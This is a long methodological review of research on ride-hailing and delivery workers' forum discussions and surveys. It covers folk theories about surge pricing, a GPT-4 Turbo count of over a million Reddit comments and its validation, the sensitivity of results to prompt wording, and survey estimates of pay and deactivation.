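Workers who compete with each other can also blame each other. Watkins (2022), in *Have you learned your lesson?*, studied how gig workers on an online forum talked about scams. Such talk can protect other members, but these workers belittled the victims. They treated a victim's lack of foresight and unfamiliarity with the forum as signs that the victim was not a real member of the trade. Watkins argues that by condemning victims, workers showed that they themselves belonged. If so, some victims probably keep quiet, and the number of scam reports on a forum would understate how often workers fall for scams.

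Drivers and couriers also use forums to discuss how to protect themselves. Sannon, Sun and Cosley (2022), in *Privacy, Surveillance, and Power in the Gig Economy*, analysed posts about privacy from 12 Reddit forums for ride-hailing, delivery, freelancing and small online tasks. Workers felt that platforms and customers both watched them more than necessary and without explaining why. Some responded by filming themselves and their customers, at their own expense. A driver near Austin, Texas, told Rosenblat and Stark that Uber had cut his fare by about half after a passenger accused him of taking an inefficient route. He sent in dash-cam footage of the passenger directing him turn by turn, and Uber gave the money back. The study by Sannon and colleagues shows that couriers and freelancers share a concern about privacy that earlier researchers had described mainly among Uber drivers. Because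 the study selected posts about privacy, it can't show how much privacy matters to workers compared with pay.

### Whom the English-language forums miss

Most of this research covers English-speaking Uber drivers. A Brazilian driver in the United States told Yao and colleagues he found it much easier to talk in a WhatsApp group of other Brazilians than on Reddit, where he sometimes had trouble with English. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed many immigrants because they read and interviewed only in English. Private WhatsApp groups are also much harder for researchers to study than public forums.

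In *Platform scams*, Grohmann, Pereira and colleagues (2022) studied workers in Brazil using online fieldwork, interviews and the workers' own video blogs. They apply the word "scam" to dishonest treatment by the platforms themselves. Their three case studies are a useful corrective to the English-language work, but the methods differ too much for a comparison to show whether Brazilian workers have more to complain about.

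### Following changes to the app

Reddit posts from 2024 contain much the same mixture as the older ones. Researchers interested in drivers' health did a thematic analysis of 1,034 of these posts. Drivers wrote about unstable incomes, mental strain and fears for their safety, but also about the flexibility they enjoyed and passengers they liked. They knew that algorithms guided their work, and some felt the algorithms kept them from earning more. Such posts can show what worries drivers, but not whether the job has made them ill.

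The largest of these projects combined software with reading. In *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, Jiang, Wiener and colleagues examined how Uber drivers push back against the app and how Uber changes it. They downloaded 977,833 UberPeople posts from January 2015 to August 2021. After removing duplicates and most short replies, they kept only posts containing both a word about algorithmic management, such as "surge", and one about resistance, such as "strike" or "cherry pick". That left 21,047 posts, about 2% of the total. Software sorted these into topics, and for each of the 113 relevant topics the researchers looked at the keywords and read the three most representative posts, about 340 in all at this step. Rao and colleagues, by contrast, used a language model to count complaints in over a million Reddit comments.

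This is an efficient way to find the range of drivers' tactics, which included switching the destination filter off just before arriving to avoid using up the daily allowance. It can't show how common resistance is, because the researchers selected posts that mentioned it. Some of their labels also go further than the sample posts. The example for "Driver engages in GPS spoofing", or faking the car's location, is a threat to release a spoofing app if Uber extends an unpopular surge system. The example for "Driver joins lawsuit against Uber" is advice to a Canadian to email the lawyers. Both posts are good evidence that drivers discussed these tactics, but weaker evidence that they used them.

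To track changes in the app, Jiang and colleagues collected about 200 more posts by hand in 2023, mostly from local sections such as San Francisco and Los Angeles, in which drivers discussed new features, update notices and suspected changes to the algorithm. They compared these posts with 275 of Uber's release notes from October 2016 to September 2023, 167 YouTube videos and 22 interviews. The release notes supply dates, while the posts and videos record what drivers noticed and how they reacted. This is better evidence than drivers' memories alone, but if Uber changed dispatch without announcing it, the only evidence would be drivers' suspicions.

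The researchers describe a cycle in which drivers lose some control over their work, look for a tactic that will restore it, and start again when Uber changes the app. Some drivers have a harder time finding a tactic than others. One former driver saw on a forum that others were still making good money, but they wouldn't explain how in public because they believed the companies had people reading the posts. He had to join private groups to find out.

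### The life of a folk theory

Drivers on the early forums often advised newcomers, "Don't chase the surge". This advice rests on a folk theory that the extra money will be gone by the time a driver gets there. Rosenblat and Stark show how experiences on the road contributed to such a theory.

One driver complained on a forum that he had gone to a surging area and waited 30 minutes without a request, and he posted a picture of his car on the map. Other drivers had had similar experiences and offered explanations. Perhaps so many drivers had gone to the area that it no longer had a shortage. Uber also based the surge on the passenger's location, not the driver's, so a driver waiting where fares were 3.5 times the normal rate could receive a request from a neighbouring area at 1.5 times. Some blamed passengers who set their pickup point just outside the surge and then phoned to redirect the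 driver.

Uber's messages added to the confusion because they described current demand and forecasts in much the same language. When one driver asked why Uber had promised the biggest night of the year "when everything is dead", a support worker replied that the prediction came from previous years' data and could never be completely accurate. Surge became a major topic on the forums, although Uber said in 2014 that it affected fewer than 10% of trips, so the amount of discussion was a poor guide to how often surge occurred.

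Drivers then try to manipulate the system. The former driver who had joined private groups told Jiang and colleagues that he used to go where he expected a surge and switch on the app only once the surge had started. Others stayed offline until they were in position, to drive the price up. He said this worked for short periods, but later the surge failed to appear or he couldn't log on, and he concluded that Uber had changed the algorithm. McDaid found that Australian drivers also switched the app off and on to confuse it.

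He may have been right about Uber. For *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) interviewed 37 managers at food and grocery delivery platforms and found that platforms notice workers' tactics, interpret them and act on them. But demand changes from one Friday to the next, and a driver who heads for a surge never learns what he would have earned by staying where he was. When a trick stops working, he can't easily tell whether the company has blocked it or he had been lucky before.

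Some of the interviewed drivers kept their acceptance rates high because they believed that declining offers brings worse ones. Luck makes this belief even harder to test. Suppose that half of all offers are poor and that they arrive in random order. The chance that the next five offers after a refusal are all poor is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. If 1,000 drivers each decline one offer, about 31 will then get five poor offers in a row by chance alone. Those 31 have a reason to post "Did anybody else...?" that the other 969 lack, and the drivers most likely to answer are those who have noticed the same thing.

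The belief is partly true, because acceptance rates count towards DoorDash's and Uber's tiers. Drivers can't tell whether refusals also have an undisclosed effect. An Uber driver might refuse ten Exclusive requests in a row as a test, but the rate covers the last 100, so it would fall by ten points at most. The time of day and the number of drivers nearby would also have changed during the test.

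The rules change too, and old posts stay online. In 2015, Uber required drivers to accept a high share of requests, such as 80% or 90%. An UberPeople member later assured others that they could reject any ride and would get "intimidating emails", but probably wouldn't lose access just for that. By 2023, Uber said much the same about deactivation. A new driver who searches the forum may find advice from all these periods, including warnings that were once accurate.

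## Counting complaints in over a million Reddit comments

The largest set of hand-labelled posts that Rao and colleagues could find in research on gig workers' forums contained about 2,600. They wanted to cover four years of discussion on two Reddit forums, r/uberdrivers and r/lyftdrivers, or about 65 million words. Reading it all at 250 words a minute would take one person about 4,300 hours, or two years of full-time work. They instead used GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model from OpenAI, which cost $1,662.30. A large language model is software trained on huge amounts of text that writes a response to an instruction, or prompt.

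The same five researchers describe the method in *QuaLLM* (2024). Their 2025 paper on transparency uses the results alongside the nine interviews. After dropping the shortest 10% of posts and comments, they had 65,377 posts that opened a thread and 1,392,776 comments, all from 2019 to 2022. About three-quarters of the comments came from the Uber forum. Reddit restricted researchers' access to its data in February 2023, so later discussions would have been harder to get.

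### Four prompts

The researchers grouped the threads into 13,077 batches of five, keeping each thread's opening post and all its comments. An average batch held about 107 comments and 5,000 words. The researchers then ran four prompts through GPT-4 Turbo.

For each batch, the generation prompt instructed the model to write a short list of drivers' concerns about "a lack of knowledge or available information regarding the platforms' algorithms". The model had to merge similar concerns and give each a title, a brief description and a representative quotation. If a batch contained none, the model was to write "No concerns".

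The researchers used the classification prompt to sort the concerns into four themes (transparency, predictability, safety and fairness) or "Other". They had chosen these themes in advance from earlier studies and their own interviews. They then used the aggregation prompt to identify the five most common kinds of concern within each theme, and the prevalence prompt to assign every concern in the theme to one of those five kinds or to a separate "Other" category. The published counts come from this last step.

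One driver wrote that "NOBODY sane accepts a $4 ride for someone half an hour away". The researchers prompted a language model to list complaints like this, classify them, and group them into categories. The model classified most of them under predictability and created a category for poor pay on long pickups and waits, which the researchers illustrated with this driver's comment. When prompted to measure how common each category was, the model assigned 1,429 concerns to the poor-pay category.

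About 11% of batches produced no output, which Rao and colleagues attribute to causes such as throttling (limits on how fast they could send requests) and "content issues". If "content issues" means that a filter rejected threads describing violence or sexual harassment, the results understate drivers' safety concerns. The remaining 11,600 or so batches produced 58,728 concerns, about five each.

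A concern is one item on the list that the model wrote for a batch of five threads, not a post, a worker or an incident. The model has to merge similar complaints, so a batch in which 60 drivers complain about a missing bonus should add one concern to the total, the same as a batch in which only one driver does. A driver who posts the same complaint in ten threads could add ten concerns if each thread is in a different batch. The counts are closer to a measure of how often a subject came up across the forums than of how many drivers it affected.

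This makes it hard to accept everything Rao and colleagues conclude from the totals. They cite the forums' more than 400,000 members as a sign of how widespread the harms are, but some members only read, and the counts don't show how many complained. Likewise, the paper's figure of 21% for problems with bonuses is a share of the harms on the model's lists, not of drivers.

### Fares and bonuses lead the list

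| Theme | Concerns | Share | Leading concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explanation | 24,721 | 42% | How fares are calculated (7,202); how the app assigns rides and determines earnings (2,765); how surge works and where it applies (1,858); cancellation rules and fees (1,197) |
| Predictability and workers' control | 12,728 | 22% | Income that varies with surge and quests (2,953); changes to the algorithm (2,408); pay for long pickups and waits (1,429); the number of other drivers (658) |
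| Safety and time | 6,144 | 10.5% | Navigation faults (1,208); false complaints (990); multitasking and unsafe areas (909); getting support (863); pay for stops and extra tasks (856) |
| Fairness | 4,280 | 7% | The driver's share of the fare (1,025); deactivation (850); how ratings work and affect offers (384) |
| Other | 10,855 | 18.5% | No breakdown |

The table leaves out a large group of complaints about bonuses. Drivers found the terms unclear and the conditions hard to meet, so bonuses came up under both transparency and predictability. Rao and colleagues give a single count of 6,679 that covers both understanding bonuses and qualifying for them.

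Drivers on these forums evidently talked a great deal about how the app calculates their pay. Fare calculation and bonuses each accounted for more than 6,000 concerns, compared with 384 about ratings and 151 about algorithms favouring certain drivers. Differences this large would probably remain even if a fair number of concerns were mislabelled.

The theme totals are less certain, because they depend on how the researchers defined each theme. The classification prompt described fairness as a matter of algorithmic wage discrimination and listed the platform's take rate under transparency, so a driver's complaint that Uber kept 60% of a fare could belong in either. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026), a review of how researchers use language models on interviews and similar texts, uses the $4 ride as an example. A purely descriptive label might be "User confusion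 with software algorithms", but filing the comment under predictability and workers' control requires interpreting why the driver is annoyed. In this project, the researchers did much of that interpreting beforehand, when they chose the themes.

### From concerns to transparency harms

For the 2025 paper, Rao and colleagues regrouped the leading concerns under the four features that came up in their interviews. They counted 31,340 "transparency-related harms": 11,490 about promotions (37%), 9,083 about fares (29%), 7,221 about task allocation (23%) and 3,546 about routes (11%). An appendix swaps the totals for fares and routes, but its individual rows add up to the figures given here.

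GPT-4 Turbo had labelled only 24,721 concerns as transparency, so at least 6,619 of the harms in the new total, or 21%, must have come from other themes. Regrouping is reasonable, since a complaint about unpredictable surge can also be about poor information. But some of the added harms have little to do with information. The driver who was offered $4 for a pickup half an hour away knew the fare and the distance, and thought the fare was too low. But the paper counts long pickups among the route-related transparency harms.

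Even the largest group, opaque fare calculation, with 7,202 concerns, has this problem. Rao and colleagues illustrate it with a driver who got "$30 to the middle of nowhere" and then had to drive back unpaid. This complaint also seems to be about the money rather than how the fare was calculated. One quotation can't show what the other 7,201 concerns were like, but this one was supposed to be representative.

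The example for algorithms that favour certain drivers begins "Perceived favoritism by the app's algorithm", which reads more like a description written by the model than a driver's post. The example for ride assignment is a driver's folk theory that high acceptance rates and good ratings bring more lucrative rides. The 2,765 concerns in that group therefore show how often the subject came up, but not whether the app treats drivers that way.

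The regrouping also left out false complaints, access to support, the number of drivers and deactivation. It is surprising that a count of transparency harms omits deactivation, because drivers often complain that nobody tells them why they were deactivated.

### Checking the model's work

The researchers tested each step, with scores that run from 0 to 1.

| Step | What they measured | Score | Sample |
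|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Factuality: the share of the model's concerns that people also found | 0.55 | 125 threads |
| Generation | Completeness: the share of people's concerns that the model also found | 0.78 | The same 125 threads |
| Classification | Accuracy: the share of labels that match people's labels | 0.74 | 100 concerns |
| Aggregation | Distinctness: whether the leading concerns differ from each other | 0.80 | 47,873 concerns |
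| Aggregation | Coverage: whether they match the most frequent topics | 0.95 | 47,873 concerns |
| Prevalence | Accuracy: the share of labels that match people's labels | 0.82 | 100 concerns |

To check the generation step, two researchers together read the 125 threads and their 2,511 comments, wrote their own list of concerns and compared it with the model's. The model's list included 78% of the concerns on theirs, which is decent for forum posts full of jokes and abbreviations. But 45% of the model's entries were not on the researchers' list.

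Rao and colleagues explain that most of these extra concerns were real complaints from drivers that didn't directly concern algorithms. The two people reading that many comments may also have missed some valid concerns. The researchers deliberately kept the generation prompt broad because they preferred to collect too much, and they write that the classification step mostly moved the irrelevant items into "Other".

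The totals don't support that last point. If 45% of all 58,728 concerns would fail the same check, about 26,400 are failures, but the classification step put only 10,855 concerns in "Other". Even if all of those were failures, about 15,600 more would remain in the four themes, making up a third of the concerns there. Rao and colleagues don't make this calculation, and it assumes that the 125 threads were typical. At the usual rate, those threads would have produced only about 120 concerns, so sampling error alone could put the true failure rate as low as 36%. Even then, about a fifth of the concerns in the four themes would be irrelevant.

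Some of them may have dropped out later. By subtraction, roughly 13,200 more concerns went into the prevalence step's own "Other" category. The researchers calculated the 42% for transparency as a whole before this second sorting, so the counts for particular complaints, such as fare calculation, may be cleaner. However, the prevalence prompt covered only the kind of complaint, not whether it had anything to do with an algorithm.

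An accuracy of 0.74 also matters more for small themes than for large ones. If the classification step mislabelled 26% of the 58,728 concerns, it made about 15,300 errors, more than three times the number of concerns under fairness. A modest number of errors that moved concerns into or out of that theme could change its 7% share considerably. Rao and colleagues argue that a concern can often fit several themes, so a misplaced one still contributes to the later steps. That is a good defence of the list of complaints, which needs each complaint to appear under some theme, but it doesn't help much with comparing the themes' percentages.

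The themes do overlap. In *QuaLLM*, the two researchers' agreement with each other was only 0.59 and 0.63 on the two labelling tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with the model was 0.54 and 0.61. The model therefore agreed with the researchers nearly as much as they agreed with each other, so a better model wouldn't necessarily score much higher with the same definitions.

The high scores for aggregation offer only limited reassurance, because the researchers checked the leading concerns against the lists GPT-4 Turbo had already written, not against the drivers' posts. They ran a topic model, which groups texts that use similar language, on those lists and checked whether its topics matched the leading concerns. The results suggest that GPT-4 Turbo summarised its own lists well, but the check can't detect concerns that it missed or wrongly included when it made them.

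### How the question affects the count

The generation prompt specified complaints about missing information. The classification prompt then labeled every item a "transparency concern" before the model assigned it a theme, and described the transparency theme first. This wording very likely raised the transparency share, but we can't tell by how much without a second run. Drivers who understood their pay but thought it was too low were less likely to be counted, or the model may have described their complaint as one about unclear pay.

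*How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same research group, suggests how large such effects can be. It adapted the QuaLLM method to study Americans' views on AI and the economy, using Reddit discussions and 1,058 interviews conducted by a chatbot. The government's role made up 26% of the interview material but only 1% of the Reddit quotations. Reddit users and interviewees are different people, which may explain some of the difference. But one of the three questions behind the interviews was what the government should do, and the Reddit users had not been asked this.

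Small changes to a prompt's wording can also affect the results. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested several rewordings of a labelling prompt about investors, all with the same meaning. Rearranging the clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other versions, and turning verbs into nouns moved them by 16.5 points compared with the original. Swapping in synonyms moved them by only about 3 points, which could have been chance. These figures come from one task and may not apply to drivers' complaints. If they did, a shift of 8 points, the smallest from rearranging clauses, could turn the 42% for transparency into 34% or 50%.

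*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) likewise reports that prompts with the same meaning can produce different labels. It argues that researchers should test a prompt as they would a measuring instrument before relying on it, and publish the range of results from several wordings instead of one number. The counts from the drivers' forums come from a single wording of each prompt.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that explicit rules for each category improved agreement between models' and people's labels more than any other prompt feature did, but they raised it by only about 0.03. The prompt used to classify the drivers' concerns already defined each theme and gave examples.

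In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how such errors affect a study's conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, had 18 language models redo the labelling, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the strongest models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. A researcher who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by picking a model and trying a few paraphrases of the prompt. Yet no style of prompt was reliably safer, and the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion.

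Rao and colleagues only counted complaints and didn't test hypotheses with them, so the 31% is not an error rate for the Reddit counts. But the risk was greatest when an effect was close to the threshold for statistical significance, and smaller for large effects, and similar logic applies to the counts. It's fairly safe to say that fares came up more often than ratings, but the difference between false complaints (990) and multitasking (909) is too small to rely on.

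Baumann and colleagues also found that 100 human labels protected against false positives better than 100,000 model labels. This suggests that a small set of human labels could be used to check the Reddit results. If people labelled 400 randomly chosen posts, with no mention of transparency in their instructions, they could estimate the share of posts about each kind of complaint to within about five percentage points. The Reddit study's prompts are published word for word, so others could also rerun the analysis without the request for missing information. Rerunning 500 batches at the original prices would cost about $64.

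Rao and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They write that the model may give different answers on different runs, can perform poorly without careful checking, and struggles to identify unexpected findings. They also caution that Reddit's users are not representative of drivers. Like earlier forum researchers, they worry that forums attract people with strong opinions and miss immigrants, and they add that people who post on Reddit may be more comfortable with technology and more often male. Analyzing a million comments gives a more precise picture of the people who post, but it doesn't make them more representative of drivers.

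### Newer models and newer posts

GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and much stronger models have replaced it. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes in the generation step. But it would still return one item for 60 complaints in a batch if prompted to, and it would still look for missing information.

The posts are also partly out of date, because upfront pay spread to many American cities only in 2022, the last year in the data. Much of the discussion of fares therefore comes from drivers who didn't see what a trip would pay before accepting it. The four years also include the pandemic, which changed both demand and the number of drivers. Rao and colleagues give one total for each type of complaint over the whole period, so we can't tell from their tables whether worries about fare calculation fell when upfront pay arrived or turned into worries about how Uber sets the offer.

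No published study appears to have counted drivers' complaints again with a newer model. Liu and colleagues come closest, having used GPT-4o mini to help choose 288 relevant Reddit forums, including r/uberdrivers, and analysed discussions from 2023 and 2024. From about 5.5 million entries they extracted 122,191 quotations. Each quotation stayed linked to the title and a summary of its thread, so readers can check what the model counted more easily than they can with items merged from five threads. The researchers also compared the extracted quotations with the originals and kept revising the prompt until they and the model agreed on relevance more than 70% of the time.

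The themes from Reddit matched 16 of the 22 that Liu and colleagues had found in six reports by organisations such as Gallup and the Pew Research Center. The match is encouraging for anyone who wants a quick list of what worries people, but it doesn't test the counts. Liu and colleagues didn't try to test them, because they considered the QuaLLM method already validated. They also tested a version of the tool with 11 policy researchers. Most participants liked its speed, but they gave data quality the fewest positive ratings and wanted to know the location, race and gender of the people it quoted, which Reddit's data don't include.

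*FareShare* (2025) also used the method, but not to count complaints. It describes a tool that helps a drivers' union in Washington state estimate the wages its members lose when a platform deactivates them. For background, the researchers used QuaLLM and a commercial Reddit search tool to summarise what drivers on the two forums wrote about deactivation. Drivers complained that they couldn't defend themselves because the platform wouldn't describe the trip in question, even in anonymised form. Some had found that posting publicly on the company's social media pages got a faster answer than using the support channels. For this purpose, it is enough for a model to find relevant posts reliably, and counting them accurately matters less.

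Anyone who repeats the count with recent posts will have to watch for AI-generated ones, which hardly existed in 2022. In January 2026, a widely shared Reddit post claimed that an unnamed food delivery company ranked couriers by desperation and stole their tips. According to Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* (2026), executives from DoorDash and Uber Eats denied the claims. A fabricated post adds false material to the data, and hundreds of comments under it may come from real couriers reacting to something that never happened. The older posts are less affected because almost all of them predate ChatGPT.

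### A proposal for public reports

Rao and colleagues base their proposal for mandatory transparency reports on both the comment counts and the interviews. They doubt that platforms would publish the data voluntarily, because the companies profit from knowing more than drivers do. The reporting requirement would apply to any ride-hailing platform whose software varies drivers' pay for similar rides, matches drivers with riders, varies the platform's fee from ride to ride, or offers incentives that differ between drivers; Uber and Lyft do all four.

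The reports would contain 51 indicators, 24 of which describe individual rides. These include the times of the request, acceptance, pickup and drop-off, the postcodes at each end, what the customer paid, what the driver received and what the platform kept. Another 11 give figures for each location, such as drivers' average hours, hourly earnings and acceptance rates. Nine cover the algorithms, including the data they use, current surges and quests, and an assessment of how any major change affected drivers. The last seven deal with policies and their results, such as safety incidents, support requests, deactivations and appeals.

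Either the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, or local transport authorities would collect the data or require the platforms to maintain it in one place. Anyone could search it by date, platform and location. Platforms would keep their records for a year and government agencies for seven. Chicago already requires ride-hailing companies to disclose trip data and publishes the data.

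Some of these indicators would settle arguments that forum posts can't. The reports would list insurance separately from the rest of the platform's fee, which would remove much of the confusion over take rates. Average hourly earnings for all drivers in a city would be far better evidence of typical pay than screenshots from those who choose to post. But the definitions would need care. The proposal defines utilisation as the share of time with a paying passenger, which leaves out the drive to the pickup. A driver who waits 20 minutes, drives 10 to the passenger and carries the passenger for 30 would have a utilisation of 50%, or 67% if the drive to the pickup counted.

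Rao and colleagues also raise objections to their own proposal. Besides the risks of buried facts and crowded surge zones, they warn that publishing pricing methods could take away a company's competitive advantage or lead platforms to charge similar prices. Published incentives could make collusion easier, and detailed trip records could reveal where drivers and passengers go.

They expect the ride records to help investigators look for algorithmic wage discrimination. The records would show whether similar trips paid different amounts, but the 24 ride indicators don't include a driver identifier, even a coded one, or any offers that drivers turned down. If Uber offered a trip to one driver for $9, and then to another for $11 after the first refused, the public record would show only the $11 ride.

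## What surveys of drivers and couriers find

Unlike counts of Reddit complaints, a survey can estimate what share of drivers has a problem with pay or deactivation, as long as the people who answer it resemble those who don't. The best way to achieve this is a probability sample, which researchers draw at random from a list of nearly the whole population and can use to calculate a margin of error. But only the platforms have a full list of drivers and couriers, so most surveys of these workers use convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to reach. A larger convenience sample isn't necessarily more accurate.

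### Random samples

Without a list of gig workers to sample from, researchers can survey the general public and pick out the gig workers. For *The State of Gig Work in 2021* (Anderson, McClain and colleagues, 2021), the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 10,348 US adults in August 2021. They came from a panel that Pew had recruited using random phone numbers and, later, random home addresses. Of these adults, 1,301 had ever earned money through a gig platform, and 682 had done so in the past year. The margins of error are 4.6 percentage points for the larger group and 6.3 for the smaller one.

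Of the 1,301 workers, 78% called their experience positive and 17% called it negative. This is the best baseline available, but it also covers people who clean homes, assemble furniture or complete online tasks. Only 2% of US adults had driven for a ride-hailing app in the past year, so the sample probably includes fewer than 200 of these drivers. A result for them alone would have a margin of error of more than ten points. Many of the past-year workers also did little gig work. Only 8% worked more than 30 hours in a typical week, and 31% called it their main job.

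Surveys of current workers also miss those who have left. For *App-based Workers*, Iley, Yelin and colleagues interviewed 4,014 working-age Californians in 2022 and 2023, using a random sample of mobile phones. They contacted the same people again in 2025, and 45% responded. Of those who had been doing app-based work at the first interview, only 17.5% were still doing it. The group was small, probably 100 people or fewer, but turnover this high is unlikely to be due to chance alone. People who left were less likely to have been in poverty than those who stayed, so some had probably found better jobs. Others may have lost access to the app.

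Newer surveys ask more directly about algorithmic management. Community Service Society of New York's *New CSS Report Finds That “Control” Instead of “Flexibility” Defines Today’s Gig* announces results from a survey of 4,000 adults across New York State in September and October 2025. About 800 of them, or 20%, had earned money through gig platforms in the past year, and 70% of these gig workers said the app controls when, where and how much they work. The announcement doesn't explain how the society, an anti-poverty charity, found its respondents, so it's safer not to treat them as a random sample. The 20% share is more than double the 9% that Anderson and colleagues found nationally. Gig work may have grown since 2021, or the society may have defined it more broadly or reached more people who do it. According to City & State (2026), the society's report treats gig work as one broad category,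 so the 70% isn't a figure for drivers alone.

European data have a similar limitation. *Algorithmic control*, from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, uses a survey of online platform work, where a platform might monitor someone's screen, and not of driving or delivery. It finds that 68% of these platform workers aged 50 to 65 have their time tracked, compared with 80% of younger ones.

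### Surveys that recruit through adverts, flyers and organisations

*Fired by An App* (2023), by the drivers' organisation Rideshare Drivers United, reports an online survey of 810 current and former Uber and Lyft drivers in California. The organisation ran the survey between April and July 2022 with the Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights group. They sent it to the organisation's members and their contacts and advertised it on Facebook. Drivers could answer in English, Spanish, Chinese or Arabic, so the survey reached people whom English-language forums miss. Driving was the main source of income for 81% of respondents.

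These drivers look typical in sex and race. Women made up 15% of them, close to the 14% in an older study that Uber commissioned. People of colour made up 68%, not far from the 73% that Lyft reports for its US and Canadian drivers. The sample could still contain far too many people who have been deactivated. Rideshare Drivers United concedes that its respondents may have taken part to document what happened to them.

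Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) includes a smaller survey of 127 ride-hailing and delivery workers in Texas, conducted from December 2022 to March 2023. Rideshare Drivers United again helped by hiring one platform worker each in Austin, Dallas and Houston to find respondents. They used social media and handed out flyers at restaurants, supermarkets and places where drivers wait, such as airports. Anyone who had worked for an app in Texas for at least a month could take part and receive a $15 gift card.

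Of 1,028 people who opened the questionnaire, 476 answered at least one question. Human Rights Watch then removed people who didn't qualify, repeat entries, apparent fraud and extreme earnings figures, which left 127 respondents. It says the results can't be generalised to all platform workers in Texas.

*The Gig Rights Project Survey, 2022* (Wood, 2025) describes a survey of 510 gig workers in Britain. About half were freelancers on the website Upwork. The other 257 worked locally, in driving, delivery or domestic jobs, and were recruited through adverts on Facebook and Instagram. The adverts offered the chance to win an iPad and targeted people who, for example, had listed "Drive with Uber" as an interest or Deliveroo as their employer. Wood argues that recruiting local workers only from users of these sites isn't a concern, because about 71% of British adults use them. This is a reasonable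 argument about who could see the adverts, but people still chose whether to click on them.

Adverts like these can reach workers all over a country without producing a random sample. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, used them to find 288 gig workers and described the results as a "comprehensive, national portrait". *Algorithmic Control in Platform Food Delivery Work* (Elliott-Negri, Griesbach and colleagues, 2019) combined a survey of 955 American couriers with 55 interviews and found that delivery platforms differ in how much they restrict workers' schedules and activities, so an average across all apps can hide large differences between them.

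### Surveys that platforms commission

Platforms' own research mostly stresses flexibility. Uber commissioned Ipsos (2026), a polling company, to study what flexibility means to drivers and couriers. The study describes people who fit work around caring for relatives, health problems or changes in household finances, and cites economists' estimates that workers place a high value on choosing their hours. But it is qualitative, so it can illustrate how people use their flexibility but can't show what share of workers is satisfied. Uber also chose the subject, and a study designed around flexibility will reveal less about drivers who worry mainly about their pay per mile.

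Labour advocates have long objected to company-funded surveys. Massachusetts Jobs with Justice's *App-Based Workers Speak* (2021) accuses the companies of funding "unscientific surveys, often using misleading questions" and citing the results as evidence that workers are successful entrepreneurs. Advocates' surveys need the same scrutiny, since the groups behind the California and New York surveys published their results alongside calls for regulation.

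The companies could settle some of these arguments with their own records. In 2022, Human Rights Watch asked seven of them for figures such as median hourly pay, and none provided any. When Human Rights Watch wrote again in 2025, Lyft replied with a statement about "uniquely flexible work opportunities".

### Pay

Anderson and colleagues asked past-year gig workers how fair the companies had been about their pay, and 64% said very or somewhat fair. The rest thought their pay was unfair or didn't answer. Of everyone who had ever done gig work, 52% said they understood how the companies set their pay "not too well" or "not at all well". These results are compatible, because a courier can think $9 is reasonable for a delivery without knowing why it wasn't $7 or $11.

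Anderson and colleagues did their survey before upfront pay replaced the rate card in many US cities, so the share of workers who understand their pay may have changed since.

Human Rights Watch asked workers about their earnings and expenses as well as their opinions, and from the answers it calculated a median wage of $5.12 an hour, almost 30% below the federal minimum of $7.25. This is the wage after subtracting work expenses and the value of benefits that an employer would normally provide. Subtracting benefits makes the comparison with employees fairer, but it also makes the figure lower than what workers actually have left after paying for petrol and repairs. Workers who judge their pay by the total in the app subtract neither expenses nor benefits, which may be one reason why so many call their pay fair.

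Of the 127 Texans in the sample, 95 had struggled to afford housing in the past year, and Human Rights Watch could not check the earnings they reported. The $5.12 figure is good evidence that some workers earn very little after costs, but it is a poor guide to what a typical Texas driver makes.

Waiting time also affects hourly pay. The TUC, citing research by Wood and colleagues, says British riders and drivers spend an average of ten hours a week logged in but unpaid while they wait for jobs. That would be half of a 20-hour week but a fifth of a 50-hour one, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many hours each person worked. It also relies on people's memories, whereas trip records can measure waiting directly.

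### Dispatch

Gig workers seem happier with how platforms assign jobs than with how they set pay. In the 2021 survey, 72% of people who had done gig work in the past year said companies had been at least somewhat fair in assigning jobs, and about two-thirds were satisfied with how many jobs were available and how quickly they could find them.

In the New York survey, besides the 70% who said the app controls their work, nearly four in five told the Community Service Society of New York that apps push them to work longer or at specific times. These questions are about control rather than fairness, so the two surveys don't show that opinion turned against the apps between 2021 and 2025. A driver offered extra pay at 6 p.m. could truthfully say that the app pushes her to work then and still think the offer is fair.

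Small differences in wording also matter in survey questions about ratings. Two-thirds of the New York gig workers said that customer ratings "may reflect bias based on race, gender, or language". In California, 67% of drivers told Rideshare Drivers United that they had faced bias or discrimination from customers. These results are not equivalent, because a worker can believe that ratings may be biased without having experienced bias, and a passenger can insult a driver without leaving a low rating. Neither figure shows how often biased ratings lead to worse offers.

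### Deactivation

Deactivation rates vary more than any other survey result. In California, 66% of the drivers surveyed said Uber, Lyft or both had deactivated them at some point. In Texas, 40 of the 127 workers surveyed, or 31%, had been deactivated at least once.

Recruitment probably explains part of the gap. The California invitation asked drivers to take Rideshare Drivers United's *Rideshare Job Security Survey* and introduced the organisation as an independent union. It gave the expected time as 10 to 20 minutes and offered a chance to win one of five $100 gift cards. Drivers who had been locked out had more reason to spend that time than drivers who had never had trouble.

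Differences in response rates can strongly distort a survey's results. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 drivers have been deactivated, a true rate of 30%. If 10% of each group answers the survey, 30 of the 100 respondents will have been deactivated, and the survey's rate will also be 30%. Now suppose that the invitation comes from an organisation known for fighting deactivations, and that 20% of the deactivated drivers answer but only 5% of the others. The survey then receives 60 answers from deactivated drivers and 35 from the rest, so its deactivation rate is 60/95, or 63%, more than double the true rate even though everyone answered truthfully.

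The Texas figure could be wrong in the other direction, because recruiters at airports and restaurants mostly meet people who still have access to an app and probably miss many whom the platforms have removed for good. The surveys also covered different states, and only the Texas one included couriers.

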